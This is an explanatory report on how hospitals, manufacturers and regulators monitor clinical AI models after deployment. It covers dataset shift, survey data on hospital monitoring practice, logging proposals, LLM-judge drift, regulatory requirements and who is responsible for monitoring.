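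A hospital can keep measuring the model's performance by calculating the score for everyone but hiding it for a small random group of patients. The outcomes of flagged patients in that group show whether the model still identifies high-risk patients under usual care. Comparing these outcomes with those of flagged patients whose doctors saw the score shows whether the alerts still help. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer to randomise clinicians, giving only some of them access to the model, and compare their patients' outcomes. This prevents doctors from applying what they learned from one patient's score to a patient whose score is hidden.

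A hospital that deliberately withholds useful alerts may harm some patients. In the example with a 40% risk, the hospital would need to withhold alerts for about 42 high-risk patients to detect a fall in that risk to 20%. If the model were still working and doctors did not recognise the danger themselves, about 13 of the 42 would have an event that an alert would have prevented, and the hospital would have learned only that nothing had changed.

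The main reply is that hospitals often don't know whether an alert helps. Fosset and colleagues write that models that perform well have rarely improved patient outcomes in prospective tests. Patients without the score may therefore lose nothing, and they still get usual care. Having no comparison group is also risky, because a model that has stopped working, or that directs treatment to the wrong patients, could go on harming people indefinitely.

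This reply is convincing for a new model, especially if a hospital introduces it ward by ward and some patients would have to wait anyway. It is much weaker once a trial has shown that the alerts save lives. A hospital could then hide only the scores near the threshold, where clinicians disagree about whether to treat, but this would provide no information about the patients at highest risk, for whom a failure would matter most.

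A hospital unwilling to withhold scores has to rely on assumptions. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) discusses a model that predicts unplanned readmissions, where doctors who trust the model arrange more follow-up for high-risk patients. The hospital first has to decide what to monitor, such as the risk under usual care or the risk with the extra follow-up. It can estimate the risk under usual care from ordinary records only if it has recorded why some patients got the extra follow-up and others didn't, and if enough similar patients didn't get it. Clinicians could help by recording why they acted on an alert or ignored it, since those reasons often aren't in the data.

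## Surveys, incident reports and official records: who is watching

The American Hospital Association regularly surveys hospitals about their technology, including whether they monitor predictive models after installation. The 2024 responses suggest that most hospitals with such models check at least some of them, but do not show how good those checks are.

### What American hospitals report

Paige Nong and colleagues published an analysis of the 2023 survey in Health Affairs in 2025. According to the University of Minnesota, 2,425 hospitals took part, and about 65% used predictive models. MedTech Dive reports that 61% of the hospitals with models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and Healthcare Dive reports that 44% had tested for bias.

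Some of the other 39% probably tested at least a few of their models for accuracy. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller breakdown of the same survey. In 2023, 63% of hospitals with predictive models tested all or most of them for accuracy, and another 17% tested some or a few. Nong's 61% is close to 63%, so it presumably leaves out the hospitals that tested only some.

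Chang and colleagues, who work at the federal office for health technology policy, also report the 2024 answers. The last column is what remains after subtracting the others, allowing for rounding:

| Check on the hospital's own patients, 2024 | All or most models | Some or a few | Don't know | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% | about 3% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% | about 5% |
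| Evaluation or monitoring after installation | 58% | 20% | 18% | about 3% |

Hardly any hospitals said they did no monitoring, but nearly one in five did not know whether they did. The survey is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the models, a nurse on the ward is unlikely to know.

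A hospital that checked a model once, a month after installing it, can also give the same answer to the question as one that updates a control chart every week. Only 51% of hospitals responded. The analysts weighted the answers to resemble all American hospitals in size, location and ownership, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that responded because they had a good programme to report.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but also counted hospitals whose models run outside the record system. In this wider group, 53% monitored most or all of their models after installation. Hospitals tended to do the three checks together. For most of their models, 47% did all three and 33% did none.

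Whether a hospital tests its AI locally seems to depend a good deal on money. Nong's team found that local testing was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or had built their own models. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the team's possible reasons for not testing: cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial incentive, underestimating the harm, and a belief that testing isn't required.

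In 2024, three-quarters of hospitals named more than one group as accountable for evaluating their predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Committees or task forces were accountable at 66% of hospitals, department leaders at 60% and IT staff at 41%. Chang and colleagues compare this to banks, where the staff who run a model, a risk team and internal auditors each check it. This works if each group has a different task, but if four groups share one task, each may assume that another is doing it.

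These figures are now two years old. The American Hospital Association (2026) included questions about AI again in its 2026 survey form.

### Authorised devices and the figure of 9%

Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after release. This often-quoted figure appears to come from a 2024 npj Digital Medicine review of 692 devices by Muralidharan and colleagues, who counted approvals that contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance.

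A study of that kind is narrower than a surveillance plan. A manufacturer can monitor its product without describing a study in the approval documents, so somebody may be monitoring some of the remaining 91% of devices. Some of the studies counted in the 9% may also miss a shift, for example because they ended after a year. The figure is therefore stronger evidence that the public can learn little about monitoring than that little monitoring takes place.

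Evidence that the devices help patients is scarcer still. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial. Three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. The search may have missed a few trials that did not name the product they tested. Even so, a hospital that finds a device's performance declining will usually have no measured benefit to compare the decline with.

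### The clinician's formal role

The 2021 letter gave frontline clinicians a list of monitoring duties, but guidance for developing and evaluating models has mostly not followed it. Evans, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*, reviewed 32 frameworks published up to September 2024. They divided the life of a system into phases, from defining the clinical problem to surveillance after release, and recorded where each framework called for clinicians to be involved.

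Twenty-three of the frameworks made recommendations about clinicians. Together, these recommendations covered most phases, but none suggested involving clinicians in surveillance or data preparation. The frameworks mostly treated clinicians as users, whose training and acceptance of the tool matter, and less often as experts. Evans and colleagues think clinicians could usefully contribute to both surveillance and data preparation. A doctor who knows why a blood test is ordered at three in the morning could warn developers about that input before the model is trained, and could report when the hospital's habits change.

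The review covered frameworks for development and evaluation, so it may have missed guidance that hospitals write for their own monitoring. It also doesn't show what happens in practice.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight vanishes once the software is in use, but this claim needs caution.

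That conclusion is too strong. A published study often ends around the time of launch, and researchers may not describe routines that a hospital sets up later. The sample is also small. Even if the twelve studies were a random sample of all projects, finding none with such a mechanism would be compatible with up to about a fifth of projects having one. The result does fit Evans and colleagues' review, since developers who follow the existing frameworks would have no instruction to set one up.

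*The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on software that writes notes from recorded consultations, warns against confusing responsibility with effective oversight. Doctors sign the notes and are responsible for them, but the text may not show that something was left out or given a different emphasis. A doctor would have to remember the consultation well enough to notice the difference.

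### Why a slow decline rarely becomes an incident report

Hospitals and manufacturers learn about many faults from incident reports. This works well for a broken pump, because the failure affects a particular patient at a particular time. A gradual loss of accuracy usually produces no distinct event to report.

The 100 doctors at the hospital in the earlier examples see 2,400 patients a month, of whom 240 have the condition. If the model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, it misses 96 cases a month instead of 48. Nobody can say which of the 96 it would have caught before. The manufacturer never promised that the device would find every case, so a single miss is consistent with a device that works as described, and the fault is visible only in the total number of misses.

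Loss of calibration is even less likely to lead to an incident report. If a model puts a patient's risk at 50% when it is really 35%, neither outcome will seem unusual.

Staff also have to suspect the model before reporting it, and a doctor who finds a missed case of sepsis is likely to think first of a delayed blood test or a busy night shift. The reports that do arrive are hard to interpret without knowing how often hospitals used the device. Ten reports could follow from a thousand predictions or from ten million, and a rise in reports could mean that the model got worse or that staff had just attended a training session.

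*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health (2026)*, a proposal for evaluating medical AI, concludes that complaints and sentinel events (unexpected deaths or serious injuries) are probably not enough on their own for generative AI. The same seems true of prediction models, for the reasons above.

Reporting can still catch abrupt failures, and clinicians can use it to pass on a change that nobody has connected to a model. ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, has extended its reporting network for medical device problems to cover AI. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), the first AI reports have begun to arrive.

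### A record of every prediction

Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a shared record of AI use, partly because these totals are missing. They base it on syslog, a standard that lets many kinds of computer record events in the same form. Hospitals already log who opens a patient's file, but those logs don't capture what an AI model received and returned.

Under the proposal, software creates a record each time a model runs. The record has nine fields:

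- a header with times and identifiers
- the model and its version
- the user or program that called it
- the patient or other target
- the inputs
- intermediate results, such as a language model's reasoning (optional)
- the output that people saw
- the outcome, when known
- any feedback from users

The software writes the first part of each record before the model finishes, so a record exists even if the model fails. It can add the outcome and feedback weeks later.

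Doctors in the intensive care unit in Bern reported that the model for circulatory and respiratory failure gave many alarms just after a patient arrived. The log matched their reports, with 16.5% of all alarms coming within an hour of admission. It also showed that these early alarms did not separate patients who later developed one of these failures from patients who stayed stable. In that hour, the first group set off about 16 alarms per 100 patient-hours and the second about 17. The team therefore stopped sending the early alarms to doctors.

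The log also showed a fault that no doctor had reported. As the time since a patient's last laboratory test rose from under 2 hours to over 22, the predicted risk fell, even for patients who got worse within the next eight hours. At the bedside, this fault means that an alarm doesn't sound. A likely explanation is that doctors test stable patients less often, so the model learned to associate a long gap with lower risk. If so, ordering fewer routine tests would lower patients' risk scores even if they were just as sick.

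As with the Epic sepsis model, clinicians in Bern noticed the excess alarms but not the falling scores. But in Bern their complaint led to a measurement within the same three-month pilot, and then to a specific repair.

Full records take up a lot of space. The Bern pilot produced 223,840 records for 212 patients, or about a thousand per patient. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping compact records for most predictions and more detailed ones for a sample chosen partly by risk. A hospital would need to include some randomly chosen low-risk predictions in that sample. Otherwise it would keep the most detail about flagged patients and the least about missed cases, which are already the hardest to find.

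MedLog is a format, so it doesn't check anything by itself. It also can't supply an outcome that nobody confirmed. It would be more useful if suppliers adopted it, because a hospital could then compare products without building a separate connection for each. The proposal's co-authors include employees of Epic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, which may help with adoption, but the pilots so far cover only four deployments.

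### Stanford's programme

In *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025) describe a programme that Stanford Health Care now uses for both prediction models and generative AI. They first decide what a hospital should do when a system goes wrong, then work out which measurements it needs. Each system has a plan that specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if the figure changes, and what that person should do.

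The plans cover three areas:

| Area | What the hospital checks | A fault from earlier sections that belongs here |
|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Whether the software is running, gives errors, or suffers from changes in other IT systems | The new internal code for amiodarone that silenced an alert |
| Performance | Whether the system stays accurate as medical practice and its input data change | The sepsis models that got worse when doctors took samples later |
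| Impact | Whether clinicians and patients still benefit | An accurate alert that no longer changes anyone's treatment |

(The examples in the last column are not from Stanford.)

Separating the three is useful because one can worsen while another improves. In the earlier example of a preventive treatment, an analyst who looked only at performance might switch off a model that was helping patients. Impact monitoring would at least prompt the analyst to check whether patients were doing better.

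Naming the responsible person in advance may matter as much as the choice of measure. The American survey found that many hospitals spread accountability over several groups, and a shared chart is no help if none of those groups has to respond to it. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is costly for health systems with limited resources. They add that impact is the hardest area to judge because departments in a large organisation can have conflicting priorities and may not agree on what counts as success.

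Another Stanford group works on individual predictions. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a policy brief published in May 2026, concerns radiology, which accounts for about 76% of the AI devices the FDA has authorised. According to the brief, many products come with little monitoring, so clinicians have to decide on their own which results to trust.

The group's Ensemble Monitoring Model runs alongside a commercial product for detecting bleeding in brain scans. Five independent models examine the same scan, and the software measures how far they agree with the product. If all five agree, the radiologist can be more confident in the result. If only two do, the software warns the radiologist to look more carefully. A hospital can run the monitor without access to the product's inner workings, which suppliers usually keep secret.

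The same agreement scores can show a trend. Suppose the models normally disagree with the product on 5% of scans, and a new scanner raises this to 10%. By the formula used earlier, a hospital would need only about 185 scans to detect the change, and no confirmed diagnoses. (These figures are invented.)

But agreement can mislead if all six models make the same mistake, for instance because none of their developers had images from that scanner. Such mistakes may do extra harm because, according to the brief, physicians are more likely to follow a system that displays its confidence. The method also uses only the image, so it can't detect a pure concept shift. This limitation matters less for detecting a brain bleed, which is visible on the scan, than for predicting who will die within 30 days.

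### When the supplier changes the model

Tools built on large language models, such as those that draft notes or summarise records, can also change while their surroundings stay the same. The supplier may replace the underlying model overnight, and the same patient's record then produces a different summary.

Strictly speaking, this is not dataset shift, because the patients, their records and their outcomes have the same distribution as before. A monitor that checks only the inputs will detect no change. But the effect on a doctor is much the same, because a tool that used to be reliable makes new mistakes and gives no error message.

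Because clinicians can't read every summary a language model writes, hospitals often use a second model, called a judge, to grade the summaries against a list of criteria. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI (2026)* points out that the judge can change too, when its supplier updates it or when someone revises the criteria. New kinds of patient can affect both models.

Suppose the judge passes 95% of summaries in March and 90% in April. With about 430 summaries in each month, that is unlikely to be chance, but there are at least three possible reasons. A hospital that has kept its March records can separate them:

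1. It asks the April judge to grade March summaries that clinicians have already graded. If the judge has become stricter, its grades will differ from those it gave before.
2. It runs the March records through the April version of the tool. If clinicians find the new summaries worse, the tool has changed.
3. If neither test shows a difference, the April patients or their records are probably harder to summarise, which is dataset shift.

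The paper recommends the first of these tests, along with rerunning old cases that once caused failures, to see whether a known fault has returned. The second test extends the same idea. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the hospital should run each record several times before attributing a changed answer to an update.

Old cases can't show whether the judge is reliable for this month's patients, so clinicians also need to review new ones. If the judge can block an output before anyone sees it, clinicians should review samples of both accepted and blocked outputs. A judge whose criteria leave out a type of harm will pass summaries that contain it, however consistent its grades are.

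A hospital may use one language model for dozens of tasks. *Large language models require a new form of oversight (2025)* argues against simply extending the methods for older models and proposes monitoring the capabilities that those tasks share, such as summarising, rather than each tool separately. An update that damages summarising would then show up in discharge letters, referrals and handover notes at the same time. Pooling evidence across tools could miss a fault that affects only one department's instructions to the model, and the paper warns that tools can become too closely fitted to particular prompts and workflows.

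The paper also recommends naming someone to find the cause of any decline and requiring staff to practise important tasks regularly without AI. If the evidence on lost skills holds up, that practice would help clinicians keep the independent judgement they need to notice a bad summary.

Many hospitals adopted language models before they had robust checks on simpler predictive models. Everson and colleagues found that 28% of the hospitals that did none of the three checks for most of their predictive models in 2024 already had a language model in their record system.

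### What regulators require

Regulators generally expect manufacturers to monitor their medical devices after release. The MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, convened an expert group that included clinicians, data scientists and people from industry. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the group's view that regulators typically set obligations and audit whether manufacturers meet them, rather than monitoring products continuously themselves.

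In the United Kingdom, the developer must show that a device performs as intended throughout its life. The Information Commissioner's Office has also advised that, under data protection law, AI systems using personal data must stay statistically accurate after release. A model that drifts could therefore break that law even if nobody has been physically harmed.

The expert group proposes judging a shift by its speed, size, cause and impact. Manufacturers would set a warning threshold and an action threshold in advance. A sudden, large shift in a diagnostic tool might lead them to suspend the tool at once, while a slow one could wait for the next planned update. Rotalinti and colleagues describe gradual drift as taking perhaps 5 to 10 years and abrupt drift as taking days or weeks. Kopanitsa's four systems, whose calibration kept declining for up to two years, fall between the two.

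To find the cause, the group also suggests that clinicians and manufacturers first check whether performance has fallen, then look for changes in patients or measurements, and finally review the labels. Clinicians can contribute a lot to the second and third steps, but the first needs an organisation that collects outcomes from many patients. The group counts a manufacturer's decision to move the alert threshold as a form of concept drift, which this report does not, because such a decision leaves the link between inputs and outcomes unchanged.

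The US FDA has developed predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes in advance the changes it expects to make to a model, how it will test each one and how it will undo an update that makes the model worse. The manufacturer can then recalibrate or retrain the model within the plan. This removes one reason to leave a failing model alone, but it works only if the manufacturer has anticipated the kind of repair that a shift requires. The manufacturer should also specify in the plan which patients' records it will use, because retraining a model on patients it has already helped can make it worse.

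The rules for newer products are less settled. According to Stanford HAI, Stanford researchers sent comments to the FDA in October 2026, after the agency asked for views on regulating devices that use generative AI.

The European Union's AI Act will probably class most AI medical devices as high-risk, which brings duties for hospitals as well as manufacturers. Those duties had not yet taken effect for medical devices in December 2026. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can detect anomalies and unexpected performance and remain aware of automation bias.

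A radiologist can reasonably be expected to notice a plainly absurd result, but no display of a single patient's result could show a doctor that sensitivity had fallen from 80% to 60%. To make that fall detectable, the manufacturer would have to show the overseer figures for many patients, and the hospital would have to choose an overseer whose job includes reading them.

### Who should do the work, and who should pay

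Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, finds that responsibility for monitoring and correcting clinical AI is not always clearly allocated. Agyei uses the term "accountability vacuum" for the gap between having laws and having someone who carries out each task. There is a good case for giving this responsibility to each of the main candidates, but each would have trouble doing the job alone.

Manufacturers know how their models work, when they update them and which inputs matter most. They can spread the cost of monitoring over hundreds of customers and could notice a problem that is too rare for one hospital to detect. In its brief, Stanford HAI asks policymakers to consider requiring suppliers of healthcare AI to set up monitoring. But manufacturers often don't receive patients' outcomes, and they have a financial interest in good results. For example, Epic reported much better performance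 for its first sepsis model than the University of Michigan found.

A manufacturer may also have no warning of another company's changes. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a study of a breast-screening AI. The AI did not change, but a software update to the mammography machine altered the images, and the number of women recalled for more tests tripled. The hospital was the only party that dealt with both suppliers.

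Hospitals have the data on patient outcomes, and their staff know when a test or a treatment changes. Some checks have to be local. Michigan and Emory, for example, needed very different thresholds for the same sepsis model, and neither could have chosen its threshold from a national average. Half of the hospitals with predictive AI also use models they built themselves, which makes them the manufacturers of those models.

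The main objection is cost. Checking for missed cases by reading charts took about 70 hours in the earlier example. A hospital that did this four times a year for each of 20 models would need 5,600 hours, or about three full-time staff. A large teaching hospital might manage that. Critical access hospitals, which are small, remote American hospitals with about 25 beds, could not, yet half of them used predictive AI in 2024. Even with more funding, they would see too few patients with most conditions to detect a change within a useful time.

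*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* proposes that developers track drift and technical stability while hospitals check that the tool is safe in their own workflow. This matches what each can see fairly well, with the large exception of accuracy, which developers can't track without the hospital's outcomes. The paper acknowledges that organisations keep their data in separate systems and face privacy rules when they share it. Unless the contract obliges the hospital to send outcomes and the developer to analyse them, both can do their assigned work without anyone measuring accuracy.

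Doctors have an interest in settling this, since they may be blamed for errors they could not detect. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, November 2026) reports on an American Medical Association brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities and argues that each should answer for its own part. This is fairer than holding the doctor who saw the patient responsible for everything, but it doesn't decide who pays for a check that needs all three.

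Regulators could fund or commission some of the shared work. In November 2026, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced that the FDA had given it a contract to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in everyday use. ECRI is looking for American hospitals to take part. Schabacker gave no timetable or budget, and the contract does not cover monitoring every device. An independent body could eventually pool results from small hospitals and compare manufacturers' figures with its own. It would still rely on each hospital to report local faults, because an average over many hospitals can hide a failure at one of them.

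Somebody in the hospital must also be able to act on a warning. According to Health Data Management, Schabacker urged hospitals to decide, before introducing a tool, how they will detect failures and who can take it offline. A hospital also has to choose who can override the tool on the spot and who decides when it is safe to use again, according to the article. Schabacker also questioned how much protection a nominal human check provides. Requiring a clinician to look at every X-ray doesn't show how often clinicians catch serious errors, so the hospital has to audit them as well as the model.
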